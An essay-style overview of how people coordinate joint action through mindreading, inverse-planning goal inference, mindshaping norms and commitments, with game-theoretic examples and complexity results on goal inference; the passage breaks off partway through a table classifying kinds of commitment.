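# Mindreading, commitment and cooperation: how predictable conduct helps agents work together

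## Mindreading, coordination and cooperation

Two people carrying a table together each have to anticipate where the other is heading, when the other will lift, turn or stop, and who will go through the door first. Psychologists call activities like this, or playing a duet, joint action: two or more people coordinate what they do in space and time to change something in the world. People manage this in two main ways. They can infer what the other person believes and wants, which is mindreading, or they can rely on a commitment, which means roughly that the other person owes it to them to act in a certain way. Either can make conduct predictable, but predictable conduct does not always lead to cooperation. Whether people cooperate depends largely on what each of them stands to gain.

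People acting together need to anticipate each other because reacting is too slow. Sebanz and Knoblich (2009), in *Prediction in Joint Action*, point out that two people could never lift a tray full of glasses smoothly if each merely reacted to the other. Each has to predict what the other will do, when and where. Vesper, Abramova and colleagues (2017), in *Joint Action*, add that two people moving a heavy sofa must also keep track of whether the partner has noticed the dog in the way, how exhausted the partner is, and whether both are taking their share of the weight. If someone has to open a door, the person nearer to it does so, and the other must be ready to hold more of the load for a moment.

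When two people carry something together, one may find it hard to tell even which way the other wants to go. Mielke, Townsend and colleagues (2020), in *Human-robot co-manipulation of extended objects*, had 21 pairs of people carry a ten-kilogram board that stood in for a table. One person led, and in half of the trials the other wore a blindfold and could learn the leader's wishes only through the board. A sideways push from the leader is ambiguous, because the follower at the far end feels a twist whether the leader wants to shift the board sideways or swing it round. The pairs still managed, and sideways shifts and turns began with different characteristic sequences of twisting forces. Slower pairs also strayed further from a smooth path, perhaps because the follower was unsure what the leader meant to do. The forces that did nothing to accelerate the board were on average about twenty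 times as large as those that did. Mielke and colleagues guess that these forces served to steady the load or to let the partner know what was coming.

Predictability is how reliably a given observer can anticipate an agent's conduct, so it depends on the observer as well as the agent. For example, in a study that Vesper and colleagues review, expert footballers were better than novices at telling from a player's body where a kick would go.

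### Reading minds and reading behaviour

Mindreading, also called theory of mind, is the attribution of beliefs, desires, intentions or feelings to others, often to predict what they will do. Researchers agree less about what the ability consists of. In *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection of papers on theory of mind and artificial intelligence, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) still see a wide gap between the scientific and the engineering understanding of it.

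People can often predict conduct without mindreading. Borg (2018), in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, describes Jill, who stands at a tap in running clothes, red-faced and out of breath, filling a glass. One observer infers that Jill is thirsty and wants a drink, and so expects her to drink. Another does not think about Jill's mind, but expects the same because they have seen many flushed runners fill glasses and then drink. Both predict correctly, so their success does not show which of them is mindreading.

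Researchers who study animal behaviour face the same problem. A low-ranking chimpanzee prefers to go for hidden food when a dominant chimpanzee did not see where it was hidden. The low-ranking chimpanzee seems to be reasoning about what its rival saw, but the psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues reply that it may only be tracking whether there was an unbroken line from the rival's open eyes to the food.

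The false-belief task separates the two kinds of prediction better. In Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner's 1983 version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out to play. His mother moves it to the green cupboard. When Maxi comes back for his chocolate, where will he look? An observer who relies on the regularity that people fetch things from where they are will say green, while one who asks what Maxi believes will say blue, because Maxi did not see the move. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) report in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* that most people over the age of four or five say blue.

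Someone who attributes beliefs can predict that Maxi will look wherever he thinks the chocolate is, however he came to think it. A sceptic can instead amend the regularity to say that people look where they last put things, which also predicts that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard. But if Maxi had watched through the window as his mother moved the chocolate, the amended rule would give the wrong cupboard. It would need a further clause for windows, another for being told, and another for being told a lie.

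Borg argues more generally that a rule about behaviour covers one kind of act in one kind of setting, while the rule that people do what they believe will get them what they want extends to new cases. Her second runner, Karthik, is also sweating and filling a glass, but the observer remembers that they watched a programme together the night before that recommended sugared water after exercise. The observer therefore expects Karthik to take the glass to the sugar, a prediction that a tally of past runners would not yield. Borg grants that people rely heavily on learned cues in everyday life, but she claims that they cannot even sort the cues into useful groups without some view of what the other person is trying to do. This seems right for humans. Borg leaves the question open for chimpanzees, although she doubts that behaviour-reading is enough for them either.

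Still, the answer "blue" does not strictly follow from the story. Apperly and colleagues note that Maxi might know his mother's habit of storing food in the green cupboard, or might have agreed with her on the move. Listeners ignore these possibilities because the storyteller gives no hint of them. Outside such stories, people must supply the background assumptions themselves, which is one reason inferring mental states is demanding.

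It is also unclear how early in life mindreading begins. Toddlers cannot easily answer questions about Maxi, so researchers watch where they look. A much-cited 2007 study by Southgate, Senju and Csibra seemed to show that toddlers anticipate what a person with a false belief will do. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, a team that included two of the original researchers, repeated the study with 160 two-year-olds and found no evidence of anticipation (*A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, 2021). *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), a collaboration between many laboratories, tested the simpler contrast between someone who knows and someone who does not. The eye movements of 703 adults clearly distinguished the two cases, but the results for 521 toddlers were less conclusive. This may be because of the toddlers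 or because of the method. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) warn that a long look can mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that bigger samples do not help to tell these apart.

### Inferring a goal from actions

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave one part of mindreading a precise form. Planning goes from a goal to actions: a person who wants to reach the kitchen works out a good route and takes it. Inverse planning goes from actions back to the goal. The observer asks which goal would best explain what the person did, and Bayes' rule supplies the answer:

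P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, or how likely each goal seemed before anyone moved. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, or how probable the observed actions would be if the person had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1.

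Suppose Anna and Ben are carrying the table. Anna thinks Ben is equally likely to intend to take it to the kitchen or to the study. He will step either left or right, and the probability that he steps left is 0.9 if he is heading for the kitchen and 0.3 if he is heading for the study.

Ben steps left. Anna multiplies 0.9 by 0.5 for the kitchen, which gives 0.45, and 0.3 by 0.5 for the study, which gives 0.15. The probability of the kitchen is therefore 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. Ben steps left again. Anna now starts from 0.75 and 0.25, and the same calculation gives 0.675 for the kitchen and 0.075 for the study, which raises the probability of the kitchen to 0.9. Each step left triples the odds of the kitchen. A step right at this point would lower its probability to about 0.56, because a step right is seven times as likely on the way to the study. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) applies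 the same procedure to animated characters, starting from equal priors and updating after every move.

Anna can also use her estimate to predict Ben's next move, by averaging the predictions for each goal, weighted by that goal's current probability. Before he moves, she expects a step left with probability 0.60. This rises to 0.75 after one step left and 0.84 after two. The same conduct would be more predictable to a friend whom Ben had told about the kitchen, who would have expected a step left with probability 0.9 from the start.

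Figures like 0.9 and 0.3 have to come from somewhere. Baker and colleagues derive them from the assumption that people plan more or less rationally, so that actions on a cheap route to the goal are likelier than actions on an expensive one:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of reaching the goal after that action)

The number β measures how consistently the person takes the best option. The person chooses at random when β is zero and almost always takes the best option when β is high. If β is 1 and the probability of a step left is 0.9, then a step right would make the trip to the kitchen about 2.2 units worse. If β were 2, the same difference would raise the probability of a step left to nearly 0.99.

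To see whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a small maze with three marked goals. The animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. While the path was the shortest way to two of the goals, they rated those two about equally. Once the dot was one step past the obstacle and its path favoured a single goal, they settled on that goal. In the most informative trials, the wall had a gap. If the dot went round the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated the goal that the gap led to as less likely, apparently because they reasoned that a dot with that goal would have taken the short cut. An observer who looked only at the latest movement would not have drawn this inference. The best-fitting version of the model allowed the dot's goal to change occasionally.

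These mazes are simple, with every goal in plain view, and the model makes the large simplifying assumption that the dot knows the whole maze. The dot therefore has no false beliefs, and the model infers only goals, whereas an observer of Maxi must also infer what he believes. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) drops this assumption and infers goals and beliefs together, by finding which combination would make the actions likely, given what the agent could have seen. People also plan badly. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model an agent that plans a little way ahead, acts and plans again, and their method can recover the goal even when the agent fails or doubles back. This matters for helping, because the person who most needs help is often the one whose actions are not working.

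### Expectations about expectations

While Anna watches Ben walk, Ben is watching her too. At the doorway he will go first if he expects her to hang back, and she will hang back if she expects him to go first. To predict Ben, Anna has to predict what he expects of her, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him. Michael and Pacherie (2014), in *On Commitments and Other Uncertainty Reduction Tools*, observe that two people may have the same goal and plan, and each be aware of this, yet still be in doubt because neither is sure that the other is aware of it.

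Two simple games show the effects such doubt can have and the limits of what it explains. In each, two players decide separately whether to contribute to something that benefits both.

| Game | Both contribute | Only one contributes | Neither contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (contributing means hunting stag) | 4 each | 0 for the one who does, 3 for the other | 3 each |
| Prisoner's dilemma (contributing means cooperating) | 3 each | 0 for the one who does, 5 for the other | 1 each |

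The stag hunt is a coordination problem, a situation in which each agent does best by matching or complementing what the other does. Two hunters, Anna and Ben, can catch a stag only together, which is worth 4 to each of them, while either can catch a hare alone and be sure of 3. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If Anna thinks Ben will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p to her on average, so she should do it only if p is above 3/4. The same is true for Ben. Anna may therefore know that Ben would prefer the stag and still hunt hare, because she suspects that he doubts she will hunt stag. Even if she believes that he doesn't doubt her, she can wonder whether he knows she believes this.

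Each hunter's best choice depends on what he expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of him, and so on in a regress. Further reasoning about each other's reasoning can't end it, because a shared expectation of hunting either stag or hare gives both hunters reason to fulfil it. Their confidence about what the other will do has to come from past experience, a custom, or a commitment.

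The prisoner's dilemma is a cooperation problem, in which everyone gains if everyone contributes but each is tempted not to. If Ben cooperates, Anna gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Even if Anna were certain that Ben would cooperate, the problem would remain, because defecting gains her the most when he cooperates.

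### Contests and joint work

Being easy to predict helps an agent in joint work but is a disadvantage in a contest. Michael and Pacherie give the example of a fight, in which each fighter tries to anticipate the opponent's moves while keeping their own unpredictable or, better still, misleading. People with a shared goal also need to anticipate each other, but each needs the other to predict them correctly.

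Anna's calculation shows how an agent can make its goal easier or harder to infer. Suppose people rarely make the awkward movement of swinging a table wide to the left, but make it twenty times as often on the way to the kitchen as on the way to the study. If Ben made this movement once, Anna's probability that he was heading for the kitchen would rise from 0.5 to about 0.95, more than it would after two ordinary steps. If he wanted to hide his goal, he would choose movements equally likely under both goals, and her probability would stay at 0.5 however long she watched. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* applies the cooperative version to animation, choosing a character's movements so that viewers infer the intended goal.

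People do something similar without any calculation. In experiments that Vesper and colleagues review, participants who knew the target of a movement raised their hands higher than the task required, which helped partners who did not know the target recognise it sooner. Partners who had to press keys at the same moment made their own timing less variable. Leaders in joint grasping tasks also steady their movements as a signal, according to *How does a partner's motor variability affect joint action?*. Competitors, by contrast, benefit from being hard to predict. Borg describes a tennis player who can tell, from cues too slight to notice consciously, whether the opponent will serve wide or down the line. An opponent who finds this out has good reason to practise hiding those cues.

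## Why inferring minds is hard and how shared norms help

It is hard to work out what someone believes and wants from what they do, even when they have nothing to hide. When Anna inferred from Ben's steps that he was probably heading for the kitchen, she had only two destinations to consider, and she already knew how likely he was to take each step on the way to either one. Real observers start without a list of possibilities. Ben may step left because the kitchen is on the left, because he wants to spare the rug on the right, or because he thinks Anna wants to go that way and he wants to avoid an argument.

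### One action, many possible minds

Philosophers trace the difficulty to holism, the idea that what people do depends on their beliefs and desires together. An observer can therefore always keep a mistaken view of someone's beliefs by changing their view of that person's desires. Someone who takes an umbrella to work may think it will rain and want to stay dry, or may expect sunshine and want to return the umbrella to a colleague. Any action fits indefinitely many combinations of beliefs and desires.

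A combination of beliefs and desires does not settle what a person will do either. In *What Is Mindshaping?* (2026), the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki points out that the same thing may frighten one person and leave another indifferent, depending on what each knows about it. Even if Anna knew that Ben wanted a drink and that he believed the glass in front of him held water, she could not be sure he would drink it, because he might think the glass was hers.

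Watching for longer rules out some combinations but never all of them. *Mindreading is an Asynchronous Joint Activity* (Apperly, Devine and Butterfill, 2025) returns to the example of Maxi and his chocolate. If he goes to the blue cupboard, he presumably believes the chocolate is there. But he might believe that it is there every day except Thursday, and excluding every such variant would take an unlimited number of observations. People are also not consistently rational. If Maxi picks chocolate over cake, cake over fruit and fruit over chocolate, at least one of these choices must be a mistake, but the rules of rational choice do not show which.

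The philosopher Pierre Jacob describes a further complication in *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, an essay for the website Cognition and Culture. Sally may believe that Cicero was tall without believing that Tully was tall, because she does not know that they were the same man. An observer must therefore keep track of both which man Sally is thinking of and how she thinks of him, which depends on what else she believes.

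A Bayesian could reply that Anna can give the belief about Thursdays a tiny prior probability and then ignore it, much as scientists ignore far-fetched explanations of their data. This helps, but her predictions are then only as good as her priors, and the Bayesian still has to explain where she gets priors that suit Ben, whom she may have met that morning.

### How long the inference takes

Even if Anna had a complete list of Ben's possible goals and all the probabilities she needed, finding the best explanation of his behaviour could take too long. In the inverse planning models that Baker and colleagues tested, the dot pursued one goal at a time, which keeps the calculation short. In his master's thesis, *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, Blokpoel (2010) objects that people often have several goals at once. His example is a mother who hears her son's stomach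 rumble, then watches him search the kitchen, reject a sour apple and eat a candy bar. She concludes that he wanted both to satisfy his hunger and to eat something sweet.

Each goal can take several values. One of Ben's goals is where to take the table, and its values are the kitchen and the study. Another is how fast to finish the job. Three goals with four values each give 4³ = 64 combinations. Twenty goals with two values each give over a million, and fifty such goals give about 10¹⁵.

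Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n². Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, compare a method that takes n² steps with one that takes 2ⁿ. On the same imaginary computer, an input of size 20 takes 4 milliseconds with the first method and about ten seconds with the second. An input of size 50 takes 25 milliseconds with the first and about 357 years with the second.

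A problem with many combinations can still be easy if there is a short cut. In the supplement to a paper with the same title as the thesis, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues showed that a general short cut for inferring several goals at once is unlikely. They translated a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a problem of goal inference. In 3-SAT, the solver sets yes-or-no variables to satisfy every clause in a list, where each clause mentions at most three variables. In the translation, each variable becomes a goal that a person has or lacks, and each clause becomes an action that the person takes only if their goals satisfy it. For example, a guest might bring champagne only if he wants to celebrate, or does not want to save money, or does not want to drive home. An observer who sees all the actions and finds a set of goals that accounts for them has solved the puzzle.

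A fast (polynomial-time) method for inferring goals would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and through it every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Goal inference is thus NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. It has no polynomial-time method unless NP equals P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Whether the two classes are equal is an open question.

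Zeppi and Blokpoel's comparison equates intractable problems with those that take exponential time. When they wrote, many computer scientists accepted the exponential time hypothesis, that 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved it, as The Standard reported in *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Lance Fortnow wrote about OpenAI's proof in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on the blog *Computational Complexity* (2026). According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step. The new algorithm for 3-SAT takes subexponential rather than polynomial time, so it does not show that P equals NP.

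A method that takes 2 to the power of √n steps, for example, is subexponential. It needs only 1,024 steps for an input of size 100, but about 10³⁰ for one of size 10,000, where an n² method needs a hundred million. NP-hard problems may thus take much less time than the figure of 357 years suggests. But goal inference has still been proven NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it can exist only if P equals NP.

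### Which limits make it fast

People do infer each other's goals quickly, so perhaps everyday situations have some feature that makes this easier. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and others examined several candidates in 2013 (summarised by Zeppi and Blokpoel). They looked for methods whose running time has the form f(k) × nᶜ, where k stands for quantities that are small in everyday life and c is a constant. The function f may grow very fast, but the running time stays manageable as long as k is small. Ambiguity is low when the most probable explanation has a probability close to 1.

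| What everyday life keeps small | Is there a fast method? | What the answer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The number of goals and the values per goal | Yes | Nothing unproved |
| Ambiguity and the values per goal | Yes | Nothing unproved |
| The observed actions, the options per action and the values per goal | No | P ≠ NP |
| The observed actions, the options per action and the number of goals | No | Probably the stronger assumption FPT ≠ W[1] |

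The methods in the top two rows work whether or not the exponential time hypothesis is true. When there are few goals with few values, an observer can try every combination. When ambiguity is low, all explanations other than the best one have very little total probability, so a search can discard most of them early.

Inferring someone's goals can be hard even when each goal has few possible values. Blokpoel and colleagues prove this for goals with only two values each, where the difficulty comes from the number of goals. They add that a single observed action is enough to make the inference hard if that action can depend on all the goals at once. This result depends only on the assumption that P differs from NP.

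The last row is less secure than the one above it because it needs a stronger assumption. If Ben has three goals with n values each, there are n³ combinations, and Anna can check them all in polynomial time. With ten goals there are n¹⁰, which is still polynomial but too many to check in practice. The problem is therefore not NP-hard for any fixed number of goals, unless P equals NP. The proof presumably assumes instead that for certain search problems, such as finding k people in a crowd of n who all know each other, no method can keep k out of the exponent of n in its running time. Computer scientists write this assumption as FPT ≠ W[1]. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* notes that it follows from the exponential time hypothesis and implies P ≠ NP. If the hypothesis is false, the assumption may still be true, but the hypothesis would no longer support it.

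Settling for a rough answer does not obviously help. *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, by Kwisthout and van Rooij, reports that many Bayesian inferences are NP-hard even to approximate. Blokpoel adds that if people do approximate, psychologists should describe the approximation and ask how long it takes. But NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and the son with the candy bar is not one of them. The results do not establish how often people meet hard cases. They do show that citing "few options" or "clear signals" is not enough to explain the speed of goal inference until someone says exactly what is limited.

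### Cheaper ways to predict people

People often avoid this problem by predicting what others will do without working out their beliefs and desires. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez emphasises roles and routines. A customer in a restaurant expects the waiter to bring a menu, take the order and later bring the bill. The customer can predict this equally well whether the waiter loves the job or plans to resign that evening.

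Bermúdez also points to simple rules of reciprocity, such as tit for tat. If Anna follows this rule in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with Ben, she cooperates in the first round and then copies his previous move. She has to remember what he did but doesn't need to know why. This works well when it is clear what counts as cooperating. But if Ben fails to turn up because his train broke down, Anna would retaliate under the rule unless she considered whether he meant to let her down, which would require mindreading.

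People also rely on traits and stereotypes. Anna may expect a colleague to return a lost wallet because he is honest, or expect a stranger in a white coat at a hospital to know the way to the wards. In *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading*, Peters (2018) reports the philosopher Kristin Andrews's argument that stereotypes narrow down the possible interpretations of what someone is doing. Peters also cites the psychologist Lee Jussim, who found that many stereotypes are fairly accurate, mostly because people notice real differences in how common something is in different groups. But even an accurate stereotype only describes what is common in a group, and Anna may be dealing with an exception.

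Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly describe a minimal form of mindreading that lies between these short cuts and the full attribution of beliefs. The observer tracks where a person last encountered an object and expects them to act as if it were still there. Maxi last encountered his chocolate in the blue cupboard, so he will go to the blue cupboard. The method also gives the right answer if he watched through the window as his mother moved the chocolate. But it ignores how people think of things. Suppose Sally saw Cicero go into the garden and now wants to talk to Tully, not knowing that they are the same man. A minimal mindreader would wrongly expect her to go to the garden, since that is where she last saw him.

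Infants seem to use an even simpler method. Huebner (2013), reviewing Zawidzki's book *Mindshaping*, describes evidence that they treat hands, boxes and teddy bears alike as agents that take the most efficient available route to a goal. This takes little effort when the goal is in plain view, but an observer can hardly use it to find out what someone thinks about democracy.

These shortcuts reduce the difficulty but don't remove it, because further information can always overturn a prediction. In an example from an essay on the website Minds Online, Bob wants biscuits and has a tin of them within reach. An observer who assumes that he will take the most efficient route expects him to reach into the tin, unless it is locked. Similarly, diners don't expect a waiter to bring the bill while the fire alarm is ringing. People handle such exceptions easily, but it is not clear how they know which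 facts matter.

### Making people easier to predict

The waiter is easy to predict partly because someone trained him, and because customers would complain if he sat down at their table and ate their bread. Mindshaping is the general name for practices like these, including imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms, that make people more alike and so easier to predict. The philosopher Matteo Mameli introduced the term in 2001. Zawidzki made it the centre of a theory of human social life in his 2013 book, and Victoria McGeer independently developed a similar view. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

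1. Any behaviour fits indefinitely many combinations of beliefs and desires, and any such combination fits indefinitely many behaviours.
2. An observer who had to choose among all of these could not reach a reliable answer in time to act on it.
3. Yet people coordinate quickly and reliably, often with strangers.
4. So something must narrow the possibilities before the observer starts.
5. Mindshaping does this, because it gives people similar habits, similar aims and a similar sense of what is relevant.

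Zawidzki and McGeer conclude that mindshaping comes first and that mindreading works as well as it does only because of mindshaping. This reverses the usual view that people coordinate well because they read minds well.

If Ben tells Anna that he believes in sharing the housework and then leaves every dish in the sink, she is more likely to reproach him than to conclude that he must believe something else. McGeer takes such reproaches as a sign that people attribute beliefs to each other largely to regulate behaviour. People also regulate themselves. Having said that he believes in sharing the housework, Ben has a reason to do the dishes, and if he does them, his statement becomes a good guide to his conduct. McGeer thinks people are authorities on their own minds partly because they can make their descriptions of themselves true, which they cannot do for anyone else.

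Some evidence supports this. Peters reports studies in which researchers led participants to believe they had made decisions and had desires that were never theirs, and the participants then acted accordingly. Expectations about other people can also be self-fulfilling. In one of Peters's examples, a cabinetmaker wrongly believes that his son wants to follow him into the trade. He gives the boy tools and praises his work, and the boy enjoys the attention and eventually does want to join the trade. Jussim's review found that such effects are real but often modest and short-lived, which suggests that a single expectation shapes people less than years of schooling and correction do.

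Zeppi and Blokpoel asked whether mindshaping could supply the limits that make goal inference fast. They suggest that it could reduce the number of things people do, and that rituals could reduce the number of actions an observer has to see. Habits and customs could keep people from pursuing many goals at once, and teaching and norms could make a given action a clearer sign of a given goal. But both fast methods also require few values per goal, and they found no mindshaping process that ensures this. Sharing the same possible aims is not enough, because the shared set may be enormous, as when everyone in a town knows the same ten thousand things a person could want from a shop.

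Zeppi and Blokpoel call the limit on values necessary, but this is true only of the methods known so far. Nobody had settled whether low ambiguity would be enough by itself, although they think it prudent to assume that it would not. Their analysis also covers only the inference of goals. Still, it exposes a weak point in the argument, because people can be alike and still leave many possibilities to consider.

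Jacob doubts that mindreading is intractable. Zawidzki argues that in the false-belief task, a child who had really mastered the concept of belief would hesitate, since someone might have told Maxi, the absent character, about the move. Jacob replies that a belief about another person's belief can be warranted even if the observer has not excluded every alternative. Someone with good eyesight is entitled to believe that there is a cup on the table without first ruling out that it is a hologram or knowing how reliable their eyes are. In the same way, a child may be entitled to believe that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard.

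This is a good objection to the claim that observers must choose among all the possibilities, but a weaker one to the claim that mindshaping makes mindreading reliable. People are entitled to believe what they see because eyesight is usually accurate, and its accuracy depends partly on the world being regular in ways that suit it. If guesses about other minds are also usually right, that needs an explanation too, and one possible explanation is that people have made each other regular.

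### Whether shaping can come before reading

In *What Is Mindshaping?* Zawidzki says more cautiously that mindshaping mitigates the problem of holism. He also argues that older accounts of coordination overlook the problem. The philosopher David Lewis explained conventions, such as driving on a particular side of the road, as regularities that people follow because they expect others to follow them. Zawidzki objects that, given holism, it is unclear how people could reliably keep track of each other's expectations. In the stag hunt, two hunters who grew up in a village where everyone hunts stag in autumn need not reason about each other's expectations.

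Zawidzki considers the main challenge to his view to be what he calls bootstrapping. If people shape each other to meet each other's expectations, they must first learn what the others expect, and that seems to require mindreading. For example, a pupil who copies a teacher has to know which of the teacher's movements are part of the lesson and which are incidental, like scratching an ear.

Some mindshaping requires very little understanding. Young rats learn which foods to prefer from smells around their mother's mouth, which counts as mindshaping on Zawidzki's broad definition. Huebner notes that other primates use force to maintain hierarchies and local rules about feeding and mating. He proposes that human abilities developed in stages. This kind of behaviour-shaping, together with the assumption that others act efficiently, may have made simple mindreading possible. Simple mindreading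 may then have made language possible, and language let people represent goals and values in more detail. Elaborate mindshaping and the attribution of full-blown beliefs would have come last.

Huebner presents this as an alternative worth developing rather than an established history. If something like it is correct, the bootstrapping objection defeats only a version of the theory in which all mindreading depends on mindshaping. Zawidzki can still say that attributing full-blown beliefs depends on mindshaping. Experiments are needed to test whether children can imitate and learn as the theory requires without simple mindreading, and the psychologist Ildikó Király takes up this question in a 2026 symposium, *Mindshaping*.

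Peters thinks neither mindreading nor mindshaping comes first, and that they depend on each other even in adults. He points out that people attribute beliefs partly on the evidence. If Ben says the table will fit through the door but looks doubtful, Anna will hesitate to hold him to it, because she can see that he is not convinced. Peters also argues that reproaches make equally good sense if people attribute beliefs both to predict others and to regulate them. Stereotypes also narrow down the possibilities, so mindshaping may not be the only thing that makes mindreading manageable.

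Peters also argues that shaping works best when it draws on mindreading. In a 1975 experiment by Miller, Brickman and Bolen, adults repeatedly told some children that they ought to be tidy and others that they were tidy. The children told they were tidy littered much less, and the effect lasted. Those told they ought to be tidy improved moderately, then went back to littering as much as before. In schools, teachers' expectations were self-fulfilling mainly when the teachers felt certain that a pupil was unusually able. Peters concludes that describing someone shapes them most when the speaker believes the description and the listener can tell.

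The littering study supports only part of this conclusion. The adults said what the experiment required, so the children only needed to believe that the adults were sincere, not to detect a real conviction. Peters could reply that pretending is hard to keep up for years, as a parent would have to. Either way, the children had to form a view of what the adults thought of them, so this kind of shaping seems to need some mindreading. Examples like this one make it hard to defend the claim that mindshaping always comes first, but they are consistent with the more modest claim that people would be much harder to read without it.

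### Mindreading as a form of coordination

Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2025) extend the idea of shared norms to what makes someone a good mindreader. They propose that a good mindreader attributes thoughts and feelings that other people, including the person being interpreted, would recognise as plausible and appropriate. The usual standard is how accurately someone identifies what is in another person's head. They propose a different one because the evidence never settles this, and because there are many ways of making sense of people who are partly irrational.

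They compare mindreading to choosing a present. Bruno has to find a birthday present for Tulip, the head of his department, on behalf of her staff. He is confident that she would most enjoy a wine-tasting class, but it might embarrass her by advertising her liking for alcohol in an office where some people do not drink. He settles on opera tickets, which she will like and will be happy for others to know she likes. A good choice depends on both what Tulip wants and how everyone else will interpret the gift.

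Apperly and colleagues divide mindreading into three steps. General rules first exclude whole classes of possibilities, such as Anna Karenina worrying about her smartphone. A few plausible candidates then come to mind, and the mindreader picks the most appropriate one. The second step is the most important, and they explain it by alignment. People who talk to each other gradually come to use the same words and constructions, apparently through simple priming rather than inference. They suggest that over the years this also leads people to think of similar things in similar situations. Someone who lies awake wondering why a friend has not called is then still drawing on shared habits of thought. This is why they call mindreading a joint activity, and an asynchronous one because the others need not be present.

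If they are right about what comes to mind, alignment might provide what Zeppi and Blokpoel could not find. If a customer could want any of ten thousand things but the shopkeeper thinks of only four, the shopkeeper has few values to compare. Someone would still have to show that the list stays short in hard cases. Even then, if the customer wants something not on the list, the shopkeeper will quickly reach the wrong answer.

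The new standard of success seems better suited to some uses of mindreading than to others. When colleagues discuss whether Bruno meant to be generous or to flatter his boss, they may have nothing to go on beyond what reasonable people would say. But when Anna predicts that Ben will turn towards the kitchen, she is right only if he does, even if everyone in the house agrees with her. Apperly and colleagues acknowledge that background assumptions suited to prediction may work less well for assigning blame. Agreement still matters for prediction in joint work, because Ben can help Anna predict him only if he has some idea of how she will interpret what he does.

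If mindreading relies on shared habits, people should find it easier to read those who resemble them. Apperly, in an abstract for the *Mindshaping* symposium, reports evidence for this from a new test with 2,500 adolescents and adults. He also reports that better mindreaders cope more flexibly with people who differ from them to varying degrees. The first finding fits the theory, but it does not show that mindshaping produced the similarity. People who predict others by imagining what they themselves would do should also be best at reading people like themselves, whatever made them alike.

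Shared norms can also mislead. An observer who expects interested people to make eye contact may conclude that an autistic colleague is bored. In the same symposium, Fernández Castro argues that when people apply a term such as "autistic", or attribute a belief or a desire, they also invoke norms about how someone should behave, think and feel, and that others may challenge those norms. This is a reason not to blame every failed prediction on the person being predicted. The observer could learn that people show interest in different ways, just as the colleague could learn to make eye contact.

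Norms also leave many choices open. Anna and Ben may share every custom about moving furniture, so each knows to warn the other about a step and to lower the table gently. But these customs don't determine whether the table goes to the kitchen or the study. Anna has to watch Ben or ask him, and if he assures her that he will take his end to the kitchen, she can hold him to it.

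## What a commitment is

Ben's assurance gives Anna a claim on him. If he then turns towards the study, she can complain that he let her down. If she had just guessed from his steps that he was heading for the kitchen, she could only conclude that she had guessed wrong. Some things that people call commitments don't give anyone a claim like this. A person can be committed to a diet without owing it to anybody, and game theorists say an army commits itself to fighting when it burns the bridge behind it.

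### The parts of a commitment

Michael and Pacherie follow the philosopher Margaret Gilbert in describing a commitment as something a person makes by an act of will and that then binds their will. The person who makes a commitment is its author, and what they commit to is its content. The content has to be something the author controls. Ben can commit to eating nothing for a day, but not to feeling no hunger at the end of it. Parents can commit to their own children going to school, because they have authority over them, but not to the neighbours' children going.

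Michael and Pacherie add that a commitment serves no purpose if the person making it expects to do the thing anyway, as when someone who never forgets to brush their teeth at night commits to doing so. This seems right for commitments to oneself, but it is less clear for commitments to other people, who may not know the person's habits. A guest may want Ben's word that he will lock the front door even if Ben has locked it every night for years.

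A commitment also has a recipient, the person to whom the author makes it, and sometimes an audience of other people who know about it. Suppose the kitchen needs painting before the table goes in, and Ben commits to painting it on Saturday. Michael and Pacherie distinguish several ways he could do this, in a typology adapted from the psychologist Herbert Clark.

| Kind of commitment | Example | Whom Ben lets down if he doesn't paint |
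|---|---|---|
| To oneself, private | Ben resolves to paint the kitchen and tells nobody | Only himself |
| To oneself, public | He tells his sister about his resolution | Only himself |
| To another, unilateral | He promises Anna that he will paint it | Anna |
| To oneself, interdependent | Ben and Anna are rivals, and each openly resolves to paint a room as long as the other does too | Only himself |
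| To another, interdependent | Ben promises Anna to paint the kitchen as long as she promises to mend his bicycle | Anna |
| Joint | They want the house ready for guests, so he promises her to paint the kitchen and she promises him to paint the hall | Anna |

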